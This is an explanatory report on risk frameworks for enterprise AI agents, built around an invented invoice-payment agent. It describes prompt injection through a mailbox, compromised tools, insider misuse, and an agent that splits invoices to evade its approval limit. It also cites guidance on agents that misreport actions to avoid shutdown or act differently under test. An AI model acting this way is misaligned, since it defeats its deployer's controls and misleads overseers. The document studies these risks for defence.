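# Risk management frameworks for enterprise AI agents: rating autonomy and privilege, and what the ratings miss

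## What a risk framework does, and what an AI agent changes

A risk management framework is a set of rules an organisation uses to identify what could go wrong, decide how much of that risk to accept, and assign named people to deal with the rest. Banks and government agencies used such frameworks long before anyone applied them to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and acts over several steps, using software tools, to reach a goal. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer, as distinct from the developer that trained the model. Deployers commonly sort their agents by autonomy, which is how much an agent decides and does without human direction or approval, and by privilege, which is what the agent may read, change or trigger.

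Suppose a company runs an agent that handles 2,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads a mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order, writes the result to the ledger and pays any invoice up to $5,000 without approval. About 160 invoices a month exceed the limit and go to a person. The other 1,840 average $250, so the agent pays out about $460,000 a month without human review.

### The risk cycle

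Risk frameworks differ more in vocabulary than in method. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) find much the same steps in the frameworks of the White House budget office, the international standards body and COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing associations. The organisation identifies its risks, assesses them, treats them, monitors what happens, reports it, and starts again.

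Identifying a risk means describing an event with a cause and a consequence. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of a statement too vague to analyse. A description that can be analysed is that a storm surge floods the data centre and interrupts the business. For the invoice agent, "the AI might make mistakes" is also too vague. The company could instead analyse the risk that the agent pays an invoice a second time and the supplier keeps the money.

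Assessment attaches two quantities to the event. Likelihood is the chance that it happens within a set period, and impact is the damage if it does. Their product is the exposure:

exposure = probability of the event × loss if it occurs

Suppose one invoice in 200 arrives twice and the agent, without any controls, pays it both times. That makes ten duplicates a month. On average, 9.2 of them are for $250 each and cost $2,300 together. The other 0.8 are for more than $5,000 each, so they add more than $4,000. The total of more than $6,300 a month is the inherent risk, which is the risk before the company does anything to reduce it.

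A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact of a loss. One example is the $5,000 limit, which sends the large invoices to a person. If that person spots every duplicate among them, the exposure drops to $2,300 a month. A second control might be a software check that compares supplier, amount and invoice number on every invoice the agent pays by itself. If the check stops four duplicates out of five, the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls, is $460 a month. The risk before any controls is often hard to observe because an organisation has nearly always taken some precaution already, so Quinn and colleagues mostly speak of "current" risk instead.

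The $460 figure depends on assumptions about how well the controls work. Controls may not have the effect people assume, according to a note to the definition of a control in *Risk management* (2018), the general standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). If the reviewer mistakenly approves half of the large duplicates, losses rise by more than $2,000 a month.

An average also hides how the losses are distributed. Ten losses of $250 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2.5 million have the same exposure, but a finance director would treat them as different problems. When there is enough data, analysts therefore draw a curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount. Quinn and colleagues show one for a made-up organisation with a chance of about 38% of losing $5 million or more in a year. Otherwise, organisations describe the risk in words, such as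 "moderate likelihood, high impact", and look up the rating in a grid. Quinn and colleagues prefer numbers but accept that some risks can't be quantified. The company can count duplicate payments in its own ledger, but it has no such record of how often an agent will do something that no clerk ever did.

Whether $460 a month is acceptable depends on the company's risk appetite. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of guidelines from the international body of bank supervisors, defines appetite as the level and types of risk that a bank is willing to assume, decided in advance. Deciding in advance matters because a company that sets its appetite after seeing the figures will tend to find them acceptable. If the invented company's board had set a limit of $1,000 a month for payment errors, the agent would pass only with the duplicate check.

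An organisation can treat a risk in four ways: accept it, transfer part of the loss to somebody else (usually an insurer), mitigate it with controls, or avoid it by giving up the activity. The company could accept the $460, buy insurance, tighten the duplicate check, or take the payment tool away from the agent and have a clerk release every transfer. It then records its choice in a risk register, a running list of each risk's likelihood, impact, treatment and owner. It checks the entries against events as they occur and reports the results upwards. The Basel Committee expects such reports to cover breaches of risk appetite, recent losses and their root causes, and emerging risks.

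### The three lines

Banks divide this work among three groups so that the people who run an activity are not the only ones to judge its risk. The business unit is the first line, which owns the risk, sets up the controls and reports the risk that remains. The second line is a separate risk function that assesses the same risk independently and challenges the first line's ratings. The Basel Committee wants evidence that it has done so. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both and reports to the board. For the invoice agent, the three lines would be the accounts payable team, the company's risk manager and its internal auditors.

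The IIA (2020), the professional institute of internal auditors, recommends a version of this scheme to organisations of every kind. The lines in its model are roles that people carry out at the same time, and need not be departments or successive stages. In a small company, one person may fill both first-line and second-line roles. The first line stays responsible for the risk whatever the other lines do, so the accounts payable team answers for an agent's payments even if the IT department configured the agent and an outside vendor built it.

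Agents are harder to reconcile with another old banking rule, the segregation of duties. The Basel Committee warns that a person or team with conflicting duties and no second party to check them may be able to conceal losses and errors. Accounts departments therefore often have one employee match invoices, another keep the ledger and a third release the money. The invented company has given all three jobs to one agent, and a second party checks only 160 of 2,000 invoices.

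### From advice to action

A language model by itself produces text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes what a model needs to become an agent. Standing instructions set the agent's role and limits. The agent usually has a memory, which carries information from one task to the next. Tools let it search a database, write a file or move money. The model plans the steps and calls the tools. The system also includes access restrictions, approval requirements and logs.

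The invoice agent's instructions hold the matching rules, and its memory might record that a supplier changed its bank account in March. Its tools connect it to the mailbox, purchase orders, ledger and bank. Each part can fail in its own way. A plan can drift from what the user wanted, and the model can call the right tool with the wrong input. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can also send text that the model may mistake for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

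Chatbots have most of these weaknesses too. But when an employee asks a chatbot whether an invoice looks genuine, somebody reads the answer before any money moves. An agent's mistakes reach the ledger and the bank without anyone reading them first, and one mistake can cause others. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that invents a stock figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or far too little. The company can reverse a ledger entry in a minute, but a transfer to a stranger's account may be impossible to recover.

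The volume of invoices makes it hard to bring back a human reader. At three minutes each, reviewing all 2,000 would take 100 hours a month, while reviewing only the 160 large ones would take eight. IMDA adds that people who approve machine output all day grow tired of alerts and come to trust the machine by habit, so the 100 hours of review might improve safety less than expected.

Official advice differs on how much a company should hand over to an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would probably rule out an agent with access to a bank account. IMDA is more permissive. It lists several normal ways of involving a human, including one where the agent works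 alone and asks for approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The invoice agent operates this way. Both bodies would want the company to assess the agent before switching it on.

### Autonomy and privilege

Autonomy and privilege are easy to confuse because the agents that attract attention tend to have a lot of both. Two simpler agents show the difference.

The first agent's only instruction is to find suppliers that bill more than their contracts allow. It has high autonomy, because it works out for itself which contracts to open, what to compare and when to stop. Its privilege is low, because it can read every contract in the company but cannot change files, send messages or spend money. The second agent pays the rent on the first of each month. It takes a fixed list of landlords, checks each amount against the lease and sends the money, following a written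 procedure that leaves it no choice of steps. It has hardly any autonomy, but its privilege is high because it can empty an account.

IMDA draws the same distinction but calls privilege "action-space". An agent's action-space depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Its autonomy depends on how tightly its instructions constrain it and how often a human steps in. A deployer can therefore change one without changing the other. For example, a looser procedure for the rent agent would raise its autonomy but add no permissions.

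The distinction also matters when estimating exposure from likelihood and impact. IMDA lists autonomy as a factor that raises likelihood, since an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to predict. It lists the scope of the agent's actions, and whether they can be reversed, as factors that affect impact. The overcharging agent may well be wrong often, but each wrong finding wastes only an afternoon of somebody's time, whereas a bad entry in the rent agent's list should be rare but could cost a month's rent.

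The fit is only rough. IMDA includes access to outside systems in both of its lists, because an internet connection lets attackers in and also lets the agent cause damage outside. Read-only access can do harm too, since an agent that has read every contract can repeat their contents to the wrong employee. The invoice agent lies somewhere between the two. It follows matching rules but has to use judgement when an invoice and an order disagree, and it can make payments up to a limit.

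### Four causes of a harmful action

IMDA sorts the harms agents cause by outcome, such as erroneous actions, unauthorised actions and data breaches. To choose a control, a deployer also needs to know the cause, and four causes need separate treatment.

The most ordinary kind of failure is an unintentional error. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent books a medical appointment for the wrong date because it misread something or made something up.

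The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they attribute every action to a trusted agent.

The same agencies imagine a case of staff misuse, in which the adversary is an insider. An agent that installs software patches has write access across company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

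Misalignment involves no adversary at all. The system pursues a goal, or uses means, that its developer or deployer did not intend. The agencies' example is an agent with the task of maximising a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because updates require restarts. (These last three are constructed scenarios, not recorded incidents.)

Error and misalignment are the hardest categories to tell apart. IMDA uses "semantic misalignment" for an agent that misunderstands a request, which looks much like an error. A workable test is whether the failure would still have happened if the agent had read everything correctly. The appointment would have been on the right day, so that failure was an error. The uptime agent did read everything correctly, and restarts do reduce uptime, so its failure was misalignment. Vague instructions will still produce cases that could be classified as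 either.

The result often doesn't reveal the cause. Suppose the invented company's ledger shows two payments of $4,500 to one supplier instead of a single $9,000 payment approved by a human. The agent may have mistaken a two-page invoice for two invoices. A fraudster may have hidden an instruction in an email telling the agent to split the bill. A clerk in a hurry may have told the agent to split it. Or the agent, told to clear the queue by the end of the month, may have split the bill unprompted because approval takes two days. In all four cases, each payment is under the approval limit and the ledger entries are identical.

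The four cases need different remedies. Better document reading deals with the first, and filtering the mailbox helps with the second. For the third, the company can restrict who may instruct the agent. It can also rely to some extent on deterrence, since a clerk can lose a job for splitting an invoice; Quinn and colleagues count warning banners and the threat of prosecution among the standard controls. In the fourth case there is nobody to deter, the input was clean, and every component met its specification.

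## Adapting bank risk management to AI

When an agent splits an invoice even though all its components work as designed, a company can draw on two kinds of risk management from banking. Model risk management covers the calculations banks use in lending, pricing and fraud detection. Operational risk management covers losses from failed processes, people and systems. Both predate AI agents, and neither fits them completely.

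### How banks manage model risk

In banking, a model is a method that turns data into an estimate. A credit model, for example, uses a borrower's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. Model risk is the potential for loss when people base decisions on such estimates. The main American text on the subject is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

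Suppose a bank uses a credit model to decide on personal loans. It records the model in an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand the risks of each. It then decides how much attention the model needs. This depends partly on the model itself, since a complex model with many assumptions and poor data is more likely to produce misleading results. The regulators call the risk that comes from the model itself "inherent risk", a term also used more broadly to mean risk before controls.

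The other part is materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business depends on the model's output, and a bank can often measure it by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the output for. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement ranks above one that selects customers to receive a brochure. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

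Validation checks whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. In an emergency, they may use it before validating it, with tighter limits on its use or closer monitoring. Validators first assess conceptual soundness by examining the design, assumptions and data to see whether there is good reason to expect the method to work.

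Next comes outcomes analysis, a comparison of the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average 3% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should then see about 300 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the typical variation due to chance is

standard deviation = √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17 defaults

Chance could easily explain a result of 320, but 450 is far too many. Real borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the validators would still have to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed. In ongoing monitoring, the bank repeats such comparisons for as long as it uses the model, because its customers, products and markets change.

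At every stage, the regulators want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. The experts need technical knowledge, independence and enough standing in the organisation. An analyst who discovers the 150 extra defaults but can't persuade the lending department to fix the model has the knowledge and independence but lacks the standing.

The bank also has to consider its models together. If the personal loan model and the mortgage model both use the same unemployment forecast, a bad forecast makes both wrong at once. Two validation teams could miss this if each takes the forecast as given. The regulators call the combined effect of such dependencies aggregate risk.

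### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced guidance from 2011, which the Federal Reserve had numbered SR 11-7, with new guidance that it numbers SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they stress that each bank should fit its model risk management to its own risks.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules don't count. In footnote 3, the agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider these "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover the invoice agent, both because it produces payments instead of estimates and because it is an agent. It doesn't cover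 the rent agent either, because that agent only follows a fixed procedure.

Banks still have to govern their agents. In the same footnote, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. But the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

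There is a reasonable case for this restraint. *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the same agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers because banks often read it as prescriptive and applied heightened oversight to every supplier. Detailed rules for agents could have the same effect and might be out of date within a year. Attorneys general, however, are pressing Congress to act, a position that Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) contrasts with the agencies' exclusion of agentic AI.

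The agencies did promise to gather evidence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, would follow "in the near future". By mid-November it had apparently not appeared. It was still a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the regulatory history in the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) doesn't mention it. The FDIC has issued its own request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it is about the agency's IT examinations.

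Banks instead got the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework published on 4 November for the agency's own examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI, so the framework covers ordinary AI products. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements. Steptoe adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

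Examiners were asking about agents before the framework came out. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which carries reporting by Reuters, lists questions from all three agencies about what limits banks place on their agents, how banks monitor and approve the agents' actions, and how they would shut an agent down. A bank that can't answer may have a difficult examination even if no rule requires it to know.

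Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority uses a broader definition of a model, which includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. The definition appears in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. A language model arguably qualifies because it uses statistical methods to turn text into more text. However, SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models.

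Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The regulator published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for insurers as well as banks. The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 go further by covering AI directly, including agents, so nobody has to decide whether an agent is a model. They keep the inventory and the materiality assessment, but base materiality on an AI system's impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it.

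### Applying the steps to an agent

A credit model's estimate normally goes to someone who decides what to do with it. The American agencies advise these users to understand the model's limitations and to consider other information. When the invoice agent makes a payment without approval, nobody has this role.

The OCC (2026) responds by suggesting that banks classify AI uses by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By these criteria, the rent agent, which the April guidance leaves out, would rank among the riskiest uses.

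The inventory carries over easily to agents, though the entries get longer. In the OCC's version, each entry links a use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, monitoring and fallback arrangements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The bank can also state the agent's purpose in testable terms, but the wording matters. If the entry for the invoice agent reads "pays invoices of up to $5,000", two payments of $4,500 for one $9,000 invoice both seem to comply. The same payments would clearly violate an entry that reads "sends every invoice above $5,000 to a person".

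Materiality also carries over, but portfolio size is a poor measure of an agent's exposure. By that measure, the company's exposure would normally be the $460,000 a month that the agent pays without review. A faulty credit model can only misjudge the loans that people put through it, but an agent with a payment tool might pay a stranger, or pay the same supplier forty times. Unless something else stops it, its exposure is closer to the balance of the account than to the monthly invoice total. According to another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC's framework suggests that examiners may look more closely at payment agents for this sort of reason.

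Conceptual soundness is harder to establish. The company can examine the parts it controls, such as the matching rules and the agent's instructions and permissions, but not the language model, because the vendor is unlikely to hand over the code or training data. Banks have this problem with ordinary vendor models too, and the Federal Reserve and its partners accept benchmarking against other models as a substitute for a full theoretical review. The company could run two agents on the same old invoices and compare their decisions, but agreement may only mean that the agents share a weakness.

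Outcomes analysis is difficult to apply to agents. An agent may handle the same invoice differently each time, so a single correct result is weak evidence of reliability. There is also no later event, comparable to a loan default, that establishes whether the agent acted properly. An agent may pay the right supplier the right amount but evade an approval step, so a reviewer has to check the sequence of actions as well as the final balance.

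The worst failures may also be too rare to measure. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability is, with 95% confidence, less than about 3/n. (The reason is that a run of n trials without the event has only a 5% chance of occurring when the probability p is about 3/n, since (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 0.05.) Suppose the company checks all 1,840 unreviewed payments from one month and finds that none was unauthorised. It can then put the true rate below

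3 ÷ 1,840 ≈ 0.16% of payments

which still allows about three unauthorised payments a month. A clean quarter would reduce the bound to one a month, and a clean year to one every four months.

This reasoning only works if the agent stays the same. A vendor can replace the language model at any time, and staff can change the agent's instructions in an afternoon. If the vendor releases a new model every quarter, the company has to start counting again each time and can never show a rate below one a month. Steptoe reports the OCC's view that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with model updates or new prompts. Repeating the tests after every change helps with frequent errors, but the evidence on rare events still has to build up from zero.

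The company also has to know when a change has happened. It may have bought the agent from an accounting software maker that rents the language model from an AI developer. Greenberg Traurig calls such a developer a "fourth party" because the bank has no contract with it and no control over it. The bank is still accountable. A contract can require the software maker to report model changes, but this only helps if the developer tells the software maker about them.

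Banks also need to adjust their ongoing monitoring. With a credit model, they mostly look for gradual declines in average accuracy, but an agent's average can look excellent in a month when it sends one payment to the wrong country. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC wants monitoring to cover infrequent events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. The agency also warns of agents that take unauthorised actions while remaining operational, a failure that an uptime monitor would miss.

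Effective challenge is still possible with AI agents, but it shifts from the model to the deployment. A good validator can rebuild an ordinary credit model and show the lending department where it fails. Few companies have anyone who could do this for a language model, and much of the evidence on how it behaves comes from its developer. An independent expert could instead test the deployment, for instance by filling a test copy of the mailbox with large invoices on the last day of the month and seeing whether the agent splits any. Her challenge would be effective only if she also had the authority to have the payment tool taken away.

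Aggregate risk probably matters more for agents than for ordinary models. If a company's purchasing agent and invoice agent run on the same language model, one flaw could lead the first to order goods nobody needs and the second to pay for them, a common-cause failure. The April guidance treats assessing aggregate risk as sound practice, but the OCC is careful in its November framework not to imply that banks must aggregate the risk from AI. Morrison Foerster does note that internal reports may cover concentrations. But a bank could follow both texts and still lack an overall view of the risk from its agents, even if it has one for its credit models.

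### Filing an unauthorised payment

Operational risk doesn't depend on the definition of a model. The Basel Committee defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events, including legal risk but not strategic or reputational risk. An agent that loses money for its deployer falls under this definition regardless of footnote 3. The OCC also places AI under operational risk, as something that can introduce, amplify or modify the risks in existing categories.

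Banks record their operational losses to calculate capital requirements and spot recurring problems. The Basel Committee sorts these losses into seven event types: internal fraud; external fraud; employment practices and workplace safety; clients, products and business practices; damage to physical assets; business disruption and system failures; and execution, delivery and process management. The last type covers mistakes in handling transactions, roughly what other companies call process error.

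The $9,000 invoice that the agent paid as two sums of $4,500 shows how the types work. Suppose the goods never arrived and the supplier has since gone bankrupt. A human reviewer would have refused the invoice. The company has lost $9,000 and has to record the loss under one of the types.

Internal fraud looks promising. The Basel Committee's definition includes acts intended to circumvent company policy, and splitting a bill to stay under an approval limit is a familiar way for employees to do that. But the act must involve at least one internal party. If a clerk told the agent to split the invoice, the clerk is that party. If the agent did it unprompted, the investigators will be looking for a culprit who doesn't exist, and it is doubtful whether software can intend to defraud anybody. (If the instruction came from an outsider's email, the loss belongs under external fraud and goes to the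 security team.)

The case for system failure is weaker. The Basel Committee's examples are hardware, software and telecommunications faults and power cuts, while this agent was running normally and clearing its queue. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that an agent can carry out unauthorised transactions without any outage or break-in, so conventional security monitoring may miss them. The standard protection against system failure is a backup, but here that would be a second copy of the agent with the same model and instructions, which would probably act the same way.

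Most risk managers would probably choose process error. It requires neither intent nor an outage, and the Basel Committee's examples include the misoperation of a model or system. Each choice sends the loss to different people, who are likely to respond in different ways:

| Event type | Who takes the case | Likely response | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud investigators and the personnel department | Look for the employee responsible; limit who may instruct the agent | Fewer people can give it instructions |
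| System failure | The IT department | Look for faults; test the backup | It restarts unchanged |
| Process error | The accounts payable team | Correct the matching rules; lower the payment limit | It works under tighter rules |

The accounts payable team's response assumes that the agent made a mistake. Suppose the team lowers the limit from $5,000 to $2,500. If the agent had misread a two-page invoice as two separate bills of $4,500, both would now go to a person for approval. But if the agent had split the bill to avoid waiting for approval, it could pay the same $9,000 in four instalments of $2,250. The duplicate check might not stop these payments, since it compares invoice numbers and the agent could give each instalment a different number.

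Inconsistent filing can also hide a pattern. Suppose the agent splits twelve invoices in a year and staff file four under each of the three headings. The fraud investigators, the IT department and the accounts payable team would each see four small cases. Unless somebody compares the files, the risk manager's annual report would show three minor problems with different causes instead of one agent that repeatedly evaded its approval limit.

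The invented company regards the two payments as unauthorised because they bypassed its reviewer, but its bank may consider them authorised. The law firm Hunton reports in *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) that several large American banks acted in October 2026 to limit their liability for customers' agents. Under JPMorgan Chase's new terms, which take effect in January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access to an account authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo has adopted a similar rule. If the company's bank had such terms, it would be unlikely to refund the $9,000.

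A loss database also misses failures that cause no loss. If the goods had arrived, the company would have owed the $9,000 anyway and had no loss to record, even though the agent would have done the same thing. In a passage that Mayer Brown quotes, the OCC offers a partial answer, suggesting that a bank may treat any activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. On that basis, the company would record the split payment whether or not it lost money, and could do so before it knew the cause.

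## Adapting cybersecurity and AI management standards

A company can record a split payment as a control failure only if someone knows what the agent was allowed to do and can see what it did. In most companies the security team has that information, because it controls access to systems and keeps the logs.

### What security practice offers

Security work starts with an inventory of assets. For the invoice agent, the list would include the agent itself, the language model, the mailbox, the ledger, the bank connection and the credentials for each. The team then does threat modelling, which means working out who might attack these assets and by what route. For example, an attacker could email the accounts payable address and reach the bank through the agent.

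Access control limits what each person or program can do along that route. The agent might be able to read purchase orders but not edit them. Defence in depth places several barriers on the same route, so that an attacker has to beat all of them. Suppose a mail filter stops 90% of emails with hidden instructions, and a check on new bank details stops 95% of the payments that the remaining emails would cause. If the two barriers fail independently, the share of attacks that succeed is

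0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200

If both barriers use the same language model to judge what looks genuine, they may fail on the same emails, and as many as one in 20 could get past both.

Incident response covers what happens after the barriers fail. The team would revoke the agent's bank credential, try to recall the payments, compare the ledger with the bank statement and fix the weakness before switching the agent back on.

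These standards usually assume that harm starts with an attacker or a flaw. In December 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a preliminary draft that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. ABA Banking Journal's *NIST releases draft guidelines for AI cybersecurity* (2025) lists the draft's three subjects as securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. An agent that splits an invoice to save time doesn't fit easily under any of them.

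Security teams also define harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity (information is wrongly altered) or availability. When the agent split the $9,000 invoice, no outsider read the ledger, both entries recorded real payments and the system kept running, so a security team could reasonably report that no harm had occurred.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance to extend security practice to agents. They sort the risks into five categories.

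Privilege risks arise when an agent can do more than its job requires, such as a calendar assistant that can read every meeting in the company. An attacker may trick such an agent into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The agencies also count stolen identities as a privilege risk. If several agents share one permanent key, a thief who copies it can pose as any of them.

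Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets the agent up. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and relies on the stored result after that. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component and uses the old permissions to reach customer accounts. The support agent isn't isolated from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker moves on to them.

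Behaviour risks concern what the agent itself does. They include misalignment, deception, abilities that nobody expected and manipulation by attackers.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. The agencies give an example that no single bug explains. A group of agents keeps handing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. One agent then generates false information, the next relies on it, and a third selects a malicious tool.

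Accountability risks appear when someone tries to find out what went wrong. If several agents jointly approve a payment that should have been rejected, each with its own narrow task and log, an investigator may be unable to tell which decision caused the mistake. Rerunning the task may not help because the same prompt can produce a different action.

The categories overlap. The split invoice can be seen as both a behaviour risk and a configuration risk, because the company set its limit per payment instead of per purchase order. Treating it as a configuration risk would probably lead to a better fix, since a limit per purchase order works regardless of why the agent split the invoice.

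The agencies want organisations to manage these risks within their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. A company that already manages identities, monitors its systems and responds to incidents can extend that work to agents. A separate AI programme would have to distinguish AI risks from other security risks, and the agencies think that distinction is disappearing.

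They also concede that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents, and that methods for evaluating agents are immature. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar position among respondents to a NIST consultation, who widely agreed that the principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

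The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also recommend that high-stakes actions require human approval as well as agreement among several agents. An organisation that followed the first recommendation would not need these controls. The agencies probably mean that organisations should start with low-risk work, since they also recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases. They suggest that organisations consider dropping or simplifying a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. If the company could persuade its suppliers to send invoices in a standard electronic format, ordinary software might do most of the matching.

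### Misalignment and deception in the guidance

The agencies are unusually direct about behaviour that involves no attacker. Besides the agent that switches off security updates, they mention systems that misreport their actions to avoid being shut down, conceal vulnerabilities they have found, or behave differently during an evaluation. Most of their recommendations nevertheless concern attackers, permissions and logs. Five bear directly on misalignment or deception, and the split invoice shows what each could catch:

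| Recommended practice | Mainly for | Effect on the split invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Test for specification gaming, where an agent meets the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose | Developers and vendors | Could reveal the habit before the company buys the agent |
| Compare the agent's current goals with an approved baseline | Vendors and operators | Finds nothing if "clear the queue" is the approved goal |
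| Flag differences between stated intentions and behaviour | Vendors and operators | Catches a false explanation but not a true one |
| Check the agent's reports against system logs | Vendors and operators | Finds nothing if the agent reports both payments |
| Assess whether the agent can get round safeguards, including human approval | Vendors and operators | Would probably reveal the split if the test included a deadline |

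The third practice can miss a violation that the agent openly explains. If the agent writes that it is splitting the bill because approval takes two days, its behaviour matches its stated intention, so there is no discrepancy to flag and somebody has to read the explanation and object to it. If the agent instead writes that the supplier made two deliveries, the check works only if it has access to the original invoice.

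The guidance is less useful for agents that recognise when they are being tested. Its closest recommendation is that developers vary evaluation conditions, including the timing and whether other agents are present. It gives deployers no method for checking whether an agent that behaved well in their own tests did so because it recognised the test.

Containment looks more promising than detection because it doesn't require anyone to know what the agent is trying to do. The agencies want operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, and they want agents isolated so that they can't write to the logs. In their conclusion, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

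### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is voluntary and covers reliability, safety, privacy and fairness as well as security. It divides the work into four functions. In Govern, an organisation sets policies, responsibilities and its risk tolerance. In Map, it describes a system's purpose, setting and components, and the people the system could affect. In Measure, it tests the system and tracks its risks over time. In Manage, it decides what to do about the results, which may mean switching the system off. Govern applies throughout the other three, and organisations repeat all four as the system changes.

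For the invoice agent, the company might fill in Measure like this, with invented results for one month:

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent pay invoices twice? | Review the ledger | $460 lost, against a limit of $1,000 |
| Does it obey instructions hidden in emails? | Send 200 test emails to a copy of the mailbox | It obeys 3 |
| Does it evade the approval limit? | Add up unapproved payments for each purchase order | 12 orders total more than $5,000; 11 had separate deliveries and invoices |
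| Do reviewers catch bad invoices? | Mix 20 faulty invoices into the approval queue | They catch 17 |

The second result is a rate of 1.5%. If 40 such emails reached the real mailbox each month, and real attackers were no more persuasive than the testers, the agent would obey one about every seven weeks. In the third row, the twelfth order is the split invoice. Adding up payments by order would catch smaller instalments too, but somebody has to check 11 legitimate orders to find the split invoice.

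Measure also includes documenting the risks that an organisation can't or won't measure. The company could record that it doesn't know how the agent behaves in untested situations. Without that entry, a manager who sees four acceptable figures may conclude there are no other risks.

NIST's framework has no pass marks. One company might accept 3 failures in 200, another might respond to the same result by taking away the agent's payment tool, and both could say they had followed the framework. NIST wrote it before agents were common in business, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have since written a profile of it for agents.

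### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued at the start of the year, concentrates on risks that come from the language model inside an agent. An attacker may feed the model hostile data, or someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. The request also covers models that pursue misaligned objectives even though nobody has tampered with them. It treats misalignment as a security risk only where it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

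In February NIST launched the programme described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is a plan for producing standards, so deployers can't yet comply with it.

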